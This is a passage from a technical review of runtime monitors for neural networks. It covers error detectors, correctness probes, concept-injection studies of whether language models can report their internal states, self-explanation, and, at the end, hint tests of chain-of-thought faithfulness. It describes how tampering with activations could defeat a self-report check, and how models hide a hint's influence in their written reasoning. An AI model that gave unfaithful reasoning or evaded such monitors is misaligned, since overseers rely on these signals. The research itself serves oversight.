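*d* = √[(*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ count how many standard deviations each activation is from its average, and ρ is the correlation between the units. In the example ρ is 0.8. All four correct answers are at a distance of 1.4, and the missed error at (4, 1) is at a distance of 4.2, so a threshold of 3 would catch it.

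A threshold's false alarm rate depends on how a unit's activations are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, only 0.3 percent of the unit's normal values lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming a bell curve without grounds and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. By that inequality, at most one value in nine can lie that far out, so the false alarm rate could be much higher than 0.3 percent.

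Real monitors have to watch thousands of units, and some will be outside their normal range on any image. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) therefore measured the share of units outside their ranges. They monitored a network that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes, and used 500 training images to compute a range for each unit that should hold about 95 percent of its values. They then compared each new image's share with those of a set of calibration images, a step borrowed from conformal prediction. If only three of 100 calibration images had a share at least as high as the new image's, the new image gets a *p*-value of 0.03. The user decides how low the value must be to trigger an alarm. This helps engineers control the rate of false alarms in normal conditions, but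 they can't use it to determine what share of errors the monitor will catch, because the calibration images need not contain any errors.

Engineers also have to choose which layers to watch, and studies differ on which work best. Hashemi and colleagues used the last hidden layers because these had given more accurate results in earlier work on classifiers. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (2025), a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, describes a study of laser-based detection in which earlier layers were better at revealing missed objects. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed guidelines for choosing layers, and that different layers and methods do best on different data. A monitor's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that the same design will work on another.

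### Comparing layers with SelfChecker

SelfChecker, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, uses more than one layer of the network. It builds on earlier work showing that a network's intermediate layers sometimes contain the features of the right answer even though the final output is wrong. In one of their examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activations in its first layer resemble those for a 1, but in the next two layers they resemble those for a 6.

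SelfChecker uses the training images to estimate, for every layer and class, how densely the activations are packed in each region. It does this by placing a small bell curve on each training example and adding the curves up. For a new image, it assigns each layer to the class with the highest density at that layer's activations. Some layers give misleading results, so SelfChecker searches on separate validation images for the layers to use for each class. If at least half of the selected layers point to a different class from the network's final answer, SelfChecker prepares an alarm. It then finds the answer favoured by layers selected for checking the alarm, and cancels the alarm if that answer matches the network's original one.

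On four sets of small images, SelfChecker caught an average of 60.56 percent of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.04 percent of right ones. The catch rate ranged from 42 to 84 percent depending on the network and the images. VGG-16 classified 92.17 percent of the ten-class photographs correctly. The figures imply that out of 10,000 images, it got 783 wrong, of which SelfChecker caught about 386 and missed nearly 400, with about 107 false alarms. This would be a real improvement for a photo library, but a landing system with no other protection would need a much higher catch rate.

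SelfChecker can also replace the rejected answer with its own suggestion. This raised accuracy slightly on the datasets with ten classes, for example from 98.87 to 99.21 percent for VGG-16 on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the dataset with 100 classes. Disagreement between the layers and the output is better evidence that the answer is wrong than of which answer is right. Xiao and colleagues assume that images in deployment resemble those used in training and validation, so their results do not show how SelfChecker would perform under new conditions.

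### Learned error predictors

Engineers can train a second model on the main network's past errors, as the designers of the forest drone did, instead of deciding in advance what a warning sign looks like.

Rabiee and Biswas compared this approach with ensembles on stereo depth, which means estimating distance from two side-by-side cameras. They trained a depth network in a simulated city and counted every pixel with an error of more than one metre as a failure. Their learned predictor took only the camera images as input. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, and F1 combines the two.

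| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in an unfamiliar district | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 16.7 ms | 17 MB |
| Three-network ensemble, calibrated | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 244.9 ms | 222 MB |
| Three-network ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 244.9 ms | 222 MB |

The calibrated ensemble was slightly better overall, and its F1 did not drop in a district that neither the depth network nor the monitors had seen in training. The learned predictor was about 15 times faster, but that ratio probably overstates the time saved on a whole robot, because the ensemble's time seems to include estimating depth. If each network in the ensemble takes a third of that time, one depth network plus the learned predictor would need about 98 milliseconds, or two-fifths of the ensemble's time.

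Each recall figure appears to average two values, one for failures and one for correct pixels, so the learned predictor's recall of 0.87 does not mean that it caught 87 percent of failures. A dropout monitor that flagged almost nothing still had a recall of 0.50, which matches the average of (0 + 1)/2 for missing every failure and accepting every correct pixel.

The main weakness of learned predictors is a shortage of errors to learn from. Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with ConfidNet, a predictor that learns from the main network's training images. ConfidNet caught 54 percent of errors on average, which they attribute to overfitting: a trained network gets few of its training images wrong, so the predictor memorises those errors instead of learning what they have in common. Rabiee and Biswas avoid this shortage by collecting errors while the robot works. The predictor can then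 learn from the frequent small errors that lead up to rare catastrophic failures. Engineers must retrain the predictor whenever they update the main network, since the new version will make different mistakes.

### Probes for correctness

In language models, the usual learned predictor is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one that works before the model has written a word of its answer. They gave six open models thousands of trivia questions, recorded the activations at the end of each question, and noted whether the answer that followed was right. They averaged the activations over the questions that the model got right and over those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction **w**. The score of a new question with activations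 **h** is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint **m** between the averages:

score = (**h** − **m**) · **w** / |**w**|

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only the question's text. The probe and the text classifier were trained only on trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
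|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. Much of the apparent self-knowledge there may just reflect the difficulty of questions about obscure subjects, which is clear from the question alone. The results on cities, birth years and sums are better evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model, because the probe's signal generalized to new subjects and the text classifier's mostly did not. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a better text classifier might generalize too. On school mathematics,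 all three methods were close to chance.

Probes can better predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem if they are trained on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems and reached an AUROC above 0.7 for several models. But the probes predicted less well as models reasoned for longer. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy on mathematics from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. This is probably because the probe is applied before the reasoning starts, and a long chain of reasoning can change whether the final answer is correct. A more flexible probe brought the AUROC back up to 0.76, so at least some of the information was still there.

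Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the activations predicted how hard people find a problem better than how often the model itself would solve it, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. On programming problems, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the probes. Still, a system that used the probes to send each problem to a model likely to solve it matched the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at up to 70 percent lower cost. A wrong prediction there wastes some computation or loses a mark, so errors matter much less than they would in a safety alarm.

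Probes can be trained on few examples. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, about 160 questions were enough for solid performance, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 from a direction based on fifty examples. That direction outperformed the model's own output probabilities, but its AUROC means that it scores a wrong answer above a right one in about three comparisons out of ten.

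A probe may detect a model's error even if the model did not "know" it was wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a sum from a model's activations even when the model wrote a wrong one. The correct result may have been present in the activations. But the activations also contain the two numbers in the sum, so the probe may have learned in training to do the arithmetic itself. An alarm built on such a probe would work in either case for the sums it was trained on, but if the probe is doing the arithmetic, we could infer little from its success about the model's other errors.

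*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models largely don't use any information their activations carry about correctness when they state their confidence. The direction in the activations that tracks accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two signals are about as unrelated as they would be by chance. The proposed repair reads the accuracy signal with a probe and then adjusts the activations so that the model states a matching percentage. This lowered calibration error in every model tested. However, the stated percentage is only as reliable as the probe, so if the probe was trained on trivia, a high percentage on a mathematics problem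 may mean very little.

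## Can language models report their own internal states?

Ordinary conversation cannot settle whether a language model's self-reports are true, because a model can imitate the self-reports in human writing. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by placing a known state inside a model and then asking the model about it, a method called concept injection. Much of the evidence for introspection in language models, and much of the dispute about it, comes from this method.

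### Concept injection

The experimenter first looks for the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread. The experimenter types "Tell me about bread" and records one layer's activations just before the model starts to answer, then does the same for many other words and subtracts the average of those results from the result for bread. The remaining list of numbers, **v**, represents what is particular to bread.

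While the model works on something else, the experimenter then adds this pattern to the activations **h** of the same layer:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations of (3, 1) for bread and an average of (1, 2) for other words. The pattern is the difference, (2, −1). If the model's current task produces activations of (4, 0), an injection of strength 2 changes them to (8, −2). A strong enough injection makes the model talk about bread whatever the topic, which suggests that the pattern does represent bread.

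In the main experiment, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The experimenter then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Control runs use the same prompt without an injection, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the injection.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate and grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The link between state and report must be internal, so a model that infers its state from rereading its own words does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it, which is close to the requirement of second-order computation. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect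 evidence for this last criterion. The bread pattern could by itself make a model say "bread", but it is harder to see how it would make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

### Lindsey's results

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Another model judged the replies, counting a success only if a reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a low false alarm rate. A model with a true rate of 3 percent would have no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in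 twenty.

The model did not report most injections. Some of its denials showed the influence of the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections disrupted the model's responses, and it might claim to see a speck of dust or produce garbled text.

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random patterns had much less effect than real concepts, producing only 9 reports in 100 trials even at a much greater strength. The ability also depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. Models without this further training raised many false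 alarms and made no more correct reports than false ones.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. If the experimenter also injected the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model said it had meant to write the word. The text was the same both times, so the answer depended on earlier activations. This ability could help reveal tampering with a model's side of a conversation, but the experiment also shows that tampering with the activations as well could defeat the check.

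Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that concept injection puts models in an unnatural situation, and that experimenters can verify only small parts of a reply. Experimenters know whether they injected a concept and which one, but they have nothing to check a model's claim against if it adds that the thought felt intrusive or emotionally moving.

### Self-knowledge that is already in the input

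Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so outside researchers have had to test these ideas on models whose weights are public. Singh and colleagues used such models to re-examine concept injection and an older type of experiment that does not alter activations.

In the older type, researchers compute labels from a model's activations and test whether the model can predict them. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of everyday actions, some unethical, and sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model a series of labeled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

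Privileged access requires more than this, because the input alone might be enough to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. The classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions. They also shuffled the ethical labels before using them to define the two groups. The groups still reflected real differences in the model's activations, but no longer corresponded to an obvious property of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

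Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. Researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Two models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48 to 57 percent of the time. The classifiers had many more labelled examples to learn from than the models did, so the comparison was unequal, but it shows that this level of accuracy is possible without any access to the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues do not claim that every experiment of this type must fail this way.

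### Injections and suggestive prompts

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access because the prompt contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues object instead that the model's state in Lindsey's experiment was unusual in every trial with an injection and in no others. A model that detected only general irregularity would therefore give the same answers as one that detected interference with its activations.

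To separate the two, they added trials with a suggestive prompt, which they call the "gaslight" condition. In these trials, they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt, before the usual instructions, with a series of sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every reply. In the two-way test, the model can answer only that the researcher injected a thought or did nothing. The three-way test adds a third option, that the researcher manipulated the prompt. The table gives the results for five models.

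| Model | "Injected" when nothing was done | "Injected" after an injection | "Injected" after a suggestive prompt | Three-way test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Rarely | Often | Often | Near chance, with too many answers of "injected" |
| Qwen-3-32B | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Mostly answers that nothing happened |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% | Fails to separate the two |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% | Gives similar answers after both |
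| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | Almost always answers that nothing happened |

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection more than four times as often after a suggestive prompt as after a real injection. The two-way test is somewhat unfair, because after a prompt with twenty sentences about its obsession with sushi, a model can only report that something is odd by reporting an injection. The three-way test fixes this problem, but no model passed it.

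One set of results suggests that the failure is not quite total. With a second wording of the three-way test, Llama-3.1-70B reported some kind of manipulation on 78 percent of injection trials, 45 percent of suggestive-prompt trials and 34 percent of trials with no manipulation. When it reported a manipulation, it called the manipulation an injection 52 percent of the time after a real injection and 38 percent after a suggestive prompt. That difference, if real, is too small to rely on, and the rates varied widely between concepts.

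The models were tested with the best injection settings found, which for Llama-3.1-70B meant injecting at the second of its 80 layers. Injecting that early is similar to changing the words themselves, which may have made the injection harder to tell from a prompt. Claude's best layer was much deeper. Claude might have done better on the three-way test, but nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on it.

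### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured them separately by injecting 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9 percent.

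About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to fall back on common, concrete and pleasant words. If they had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "flour" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect that something has happened without detecting what.

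Three further experiments support this conclusion. When the experimenters put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, the models became much better at naming the concept but only a little better at detecting the injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Right guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after as many as 43 words on average compared with about 12. Continued injection probably pushes the reply gradually towards the concept, as it would in a conversation about anything else, so naming the right concept is weak evidence of introspection.

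Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of the detections were not genuine. With injections at many of the layers, the models answered yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at one of the best settings, Qwen claimed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and answered yes 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself than to any of these other questions, so it seems to detect some injections despite its bias toward yes. But an experimenter who asked only about the model's own injections would have overestimated how often it detected them.

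### The circuits behind the reports

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that produce a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this for Gemma-3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They used an interpretability tool that breaks a layer's computation into "features", recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning.

They traced detection to two stages. By default, a small set of "gate" features in later layers pushes the model to answer no. Soon after the point of injection, a very large number of other features each respond to a different kind of unusual activation. Together these features suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes. When the researchers reset the gates of an injected model to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed gate values into a model without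 an injection, it reported one up to 25.1 percent of the time. Naming the concept relied on largely separate parts in later layers, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept patterns happen to point in a "yes" direction. If that were the whole explanation, reversing a pattern that triggers a yes would never trigger another yes. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two patterns in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both directions triggered a report, so the circuit responds to how far the activations have moved as well as which way. Its detection rate still varies widely between concepts, at 97 percent for "trees" and 0 percent for "monuments".

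The circuit seems to develop in a particular kind of training. Before any further training, Gemma reported injections about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Developers use this method to make models more helpful, not to develop self-monitoring. An engineer relying on this ability would have to retest it after every change to the training.

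In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model a prompt containing ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of the ten positions or do nothing, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". This avoids yes-or-no answers and the use of another model as judge. They read only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from its own earlier words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

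| Model | Right position after an injection | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

These are small models, and the results overstate their ability because the experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The false-alarm rate also varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama raised a false alarm 87 percent of the time.

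Zou and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found a group of "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads that mainly determine which position it reports. When they copied gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another, the model reported the router's position about 38 to 40 percent of the time and the gate's position 3 to 5 percent of the time.

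This partly answers Singh and colleagues. A general sense that something is odd could not identify one position out of ten. The models also mostly failed the task when the experimenters put the concept's word in the text without injecting anything, so they were not just reacting to a conspicuous word. But one stray word is much less suggestive than a page of leading instructions, and nobody has yet combined the two tests. Zou and colleagues also do not consider anomaly detection a rival explanation. In their view, a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting, provided that its report depends on the change, does not come from rereading its own text, and is not just the change directly affecting its choice of words. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model represents the change *as* a change in itself. A circuit in which odd activations attract attention, and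 attention selects a label, could do the task without representing the change that way.

### Training models to report checkable states

The experiments so far test abilities that models picked up by accident. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tried to train such an ability directly. Proprioception is people's ability to sense where their limbs are without looking. Geiping argues that it is a better analogy for this research than introspection, because an observer can check whether someone's arm is where they say it is.

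Many recent language models suit this idea because each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. A program can look up the answer to a question such as "which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" A model cannot have learned the answer from human writing, and in one model tested, a random guess would have only a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Geiping also trained models to report how uncertain they were about the next word and what they would have predicted if the calculation had stopped at an earlier layer.

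The training program took the correct answer from the same run in which the model processed the text, because training changes the weights and therefore which experts the router selects. An answer recorded earlier might no longer be true, and the model could then learn only to guess it from the words. To discourage such guessing, the program also gave less weight to examples where the answer was the usual one for that word.

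The models learned most of the tasks and could answer in ordinary conversation, without losing their other abilities. They did not learn to report how the router divided its weight among the selected experts. The evidence is mixed on whether the reports depend on the internal state or on clues in the text. When two experts are almost tied, rounding differences can change which one the router selects, even for identical text. The model usually named one of the two but could only guess which one had been selected. When Geiping deliberately changed the router's selection, the model's reports were right more often than chance, except when a random expert had replaced the top one.

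This training hardly changed the models' other behavior. Geiping found that measures of honesty and truthfulness stayed about the same, although the models claimed human attributes, such as having a body, less often. Accurate reports about experts are therefore no reason to trust a model's reports about its aims. The method is more promising for other states that a program can check, because the check can be used both to train the model and to test it.

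### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Safety engineers usually care more about what a model will do than about its activations. If a model could predict its own actions better than an outsider, asking it would give engineers information they could not get elsewhere.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models have this advantage. They asked models to predict, without reasoning first, a particular word of their own future answer or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, among other tasks. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). A further hint came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose predictions of what it would choose after reasoning about a dilemma were closer to its later choices than the answers it gave when it responded to the dilemma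 at once.

The other models in this comparison had not studied the model they were predicting, and a model's advantage in predicting itself shrinks or disappears when the outsider is better informed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and were asked to predict how they would behave in a set of tests. The correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Models predicted themselves best when they saw the exact test questions, but the correlation was still only 0.24.

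*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the comparison more even by training both sides. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to predict how a change to a request would alter a model's response. Each trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Training improved the predictions substantially, but a model trained to predict the other did as well as the one predicting itself. Such predictions can still be useful to engineers, but they don't need to come from the model under examination.

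Refusals matter for safety. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in several wordings, and then made the same requests in fresh conversations. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

| Model | All requests | Requests it usually, but not always, answered | Requests it usually, but not always, refused |
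|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The percentages show how often the predictions were right. Accuracy was much lower for requests on which the model's behaviour varied, which is where predictions would be most useful. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since nobody can perfectly predict a response that changes from one attempt to the next.

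Gondil did not compare the models with an outside predictor, so the high overall scores may show only that harmful requests are easy to recognise. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3 percent for requests labelled "borderline" and 57 percent for those labelled "likely harmful". If a model had those rates, answered everything milder and refused everything worse, a rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful of the five levels would be right about 93 percent of the time, without any access to the model. That matches Sonnet 4's score and beats those of GPT-5.2 and Llama.

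The predictions can still help decide which requests a person should review. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85.4 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right. If a person reviewed only the rest, they would see 146 of every 1,000 predictions, including about 28 of the 43 errors. This would not work for Llama, whose most confident predictions were right only 76.3 percent of the time, less often than its predictions overall. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions, so the reviewer would not see those errors.

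### Would "something unusual" be a useful alarm?

If Singh and colleagues are right that models detect only that something is unusual, an operator might not mind, because a prompt that tries to make a model obsessed with one subject is also worth flagging. An alarm that responds to both such prompts and injections covers more threats than one that responds only to injections. But an investigator would then need to find out which one triggered the alarm, to know whether to look for a malicious user or for someone with access to the model's software.

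The alarm would have to be far more accurate than the ones in these experiments. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves tampering, and a model detects 20 percent of these cases with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. Lindsey's 100 control trials are too few to rule out a rate that high. In 100,000 conversations, the model would catch 20 of the 100 real cases and raise about 3,000 false alarms. If its false alarm rate were one in 10,000, it would raise only about 10, and it would be useful even though it still caught only 20 percent of cases. Researchers would need tens of thousands of control trials to show that a model's false alarm rate is that low.

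These models also did much worse without a warning that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections produced a reply that suggested introspection. Macar and colleagues likewise found fewer detections and more false alarms in two open models when the prompt did not mention injections. An operator cannot warn the model about a fault that nobody expects. Researchers also don't know whether the same circuits respond to faults that arise naturally, such as an unfamiliar kind of input or a damaged weights file.

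Detection could probably improve a great deal. Macar and colleagues added one fixed, trained pattern to Gemma's activations, which raised its detection rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts with no false alarms. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but it also raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent, and no developer would want to give up refusals for this purpose. The most capable Claude models that Lindsey tested did best, so current models, which are several generations newer, may do better still, although the pattern among the weaker models was irregular.

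Reading the signal directly may be more effective than asking the model about it. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which a model received an injection but denied it. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control runs, but later layers suppressed the signal. A probe on the middle layers could therefore catch injections that the model denies. Zou and colleagues suggest attaching such a monitor to their gate heads. Macar and colleagues recommend that safety-critical systems treat a model's own report of a detection only as an auxiliary signal.

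## Can a system explain its own decisions and admit its own faults?

An alarm that signals only "something unusual" leaves the operator to work out what went wrong. An explanation from the system could narrow the search if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies the factors that actually produced the output. Some engineers have built networks whose arithmetic also serves as an explanation. Others study the reasoning that language models write before they answer, or train models to report when they have broken rules.

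### Networks built to explain themselves

An ordinary classifier's score comes out of millions of multiplications, few of which correspond to anything a person could name. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network whose last step is short enough to read:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + θ₂(*x*)*h*₂(*x*) + … + θₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

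Each *h*(*x*) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input *x*, and each θ(*x*) is the weight of that concept. A neural network computes the weights for each input, which lets the model handle more complicated data than a simple linear formula, where the weights are fixed.

Suppose a network decides whether a strip of tarmac is a runway from two concepts, white threshold stripes and the blue edge lights that mark taxiways. On a clear day it measures the stripes at 0.9 and the lights at 0.2, and sets their weights at 3 and −2. The score is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3, and a positive score means "runway". The two terms explain the decision, because they show that the stripes added 2.7 and the lights took away 0.4. At dusk, when paint is hard to see, the network might change the weights to 1 and −4. If it now measures the stripes at 0.3 and the lights at 0.8, the score is 0.3 − 3.2 = −2.9, and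 it rejects the strip mainly because of the lights.

This explanation is faithful in that its terms add up to the score, but it does not explain why the weights changed at dusk. If the network could vary the weights freely, the computation that sets them could largely determine the score, so training pushes the weights to stay nearly constant across similar inputs. The name "threshold stripes" could also mislead, because it is a person's label for a learned quantity that might also respond to a zebra crossing. An assessor would have to test the concept detectors like any other learned component.

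Researchers have since tried other readable forms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the designs into five families, based on functions, concepts, prototypes, rules and attributions to parts of the input.

### Elton's proposal

A network can also produce its explanation in a separate branch, which makes it much easier for the explanation to be wrong. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) discusses networks that judge whether a lung nodule is cancerous and score visual attributes that doctors use, such as roundness and texture. Their designers presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis because the two branches share their early layers. Elton objects that the designers gave no evidence that the diagnosis was related to the attributes.

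Elton's own work on spine scans shows how much a system's explanation could differ from the way it made its decision. A radiologist finds the L1 vertebra by locating the lowest vertebra with ribs and taking the next one down. Elton's networks for the same task were brittle and probably relied on something cruder, such as a bright object in the middle of the image. A second branch trained on radiologists' notes might still have produced explanations that mentioned ribs.

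Elton therefore proposes that a system should output a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each. A doctor might see 95 percent confidence that a nodule is cancerous but only 55 percent confidence that its edge is irregular, and so give little weight to the edge as a reason. The system should also have an OOD monitor, a "warning light" for inputs outside the range of its training data.

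The proposal includes a check that the decision and the explanation are related. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

This is zero if the two quantities are independent. Let *L*₁ to *L*ₙ be the units of the last layer that both branches share, *D* the diagnosis and *A* an attribute. Elton's relatedness score is

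*R*(*A*) = MI(*L*₁, *D*) × MI(*L*₁, *A*) + … + MI(*L*ₙ, *D*) × MI(*L*ₙ, *A*)

Suppose the two branches share two units. The diagnosis has a mutual information of 0.5 with the first unit and 0 with the second, and the attribute has the reverse. Then *R* = 0, even though both branches use the same layer. If both instead have a mutual information of 0.5 with the first unit and 0 with the second, *R* = 0.25.

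A score of zero counts against the explanation, but a high score supports it only weakly. If large nodules tend to be both cancerous and irregular, a unit that tracks size will raise the score for irregularity even when the diagnosis depends on size alone. To find out whether a factor influenced a decision, someone has to change the factor and see whether the decision changes.

### Hint tests for written reasoning

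Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can be plausible and read like an explanation even when they had little effect on the answer.

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option other than its first answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

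*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

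| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, lenient judge |
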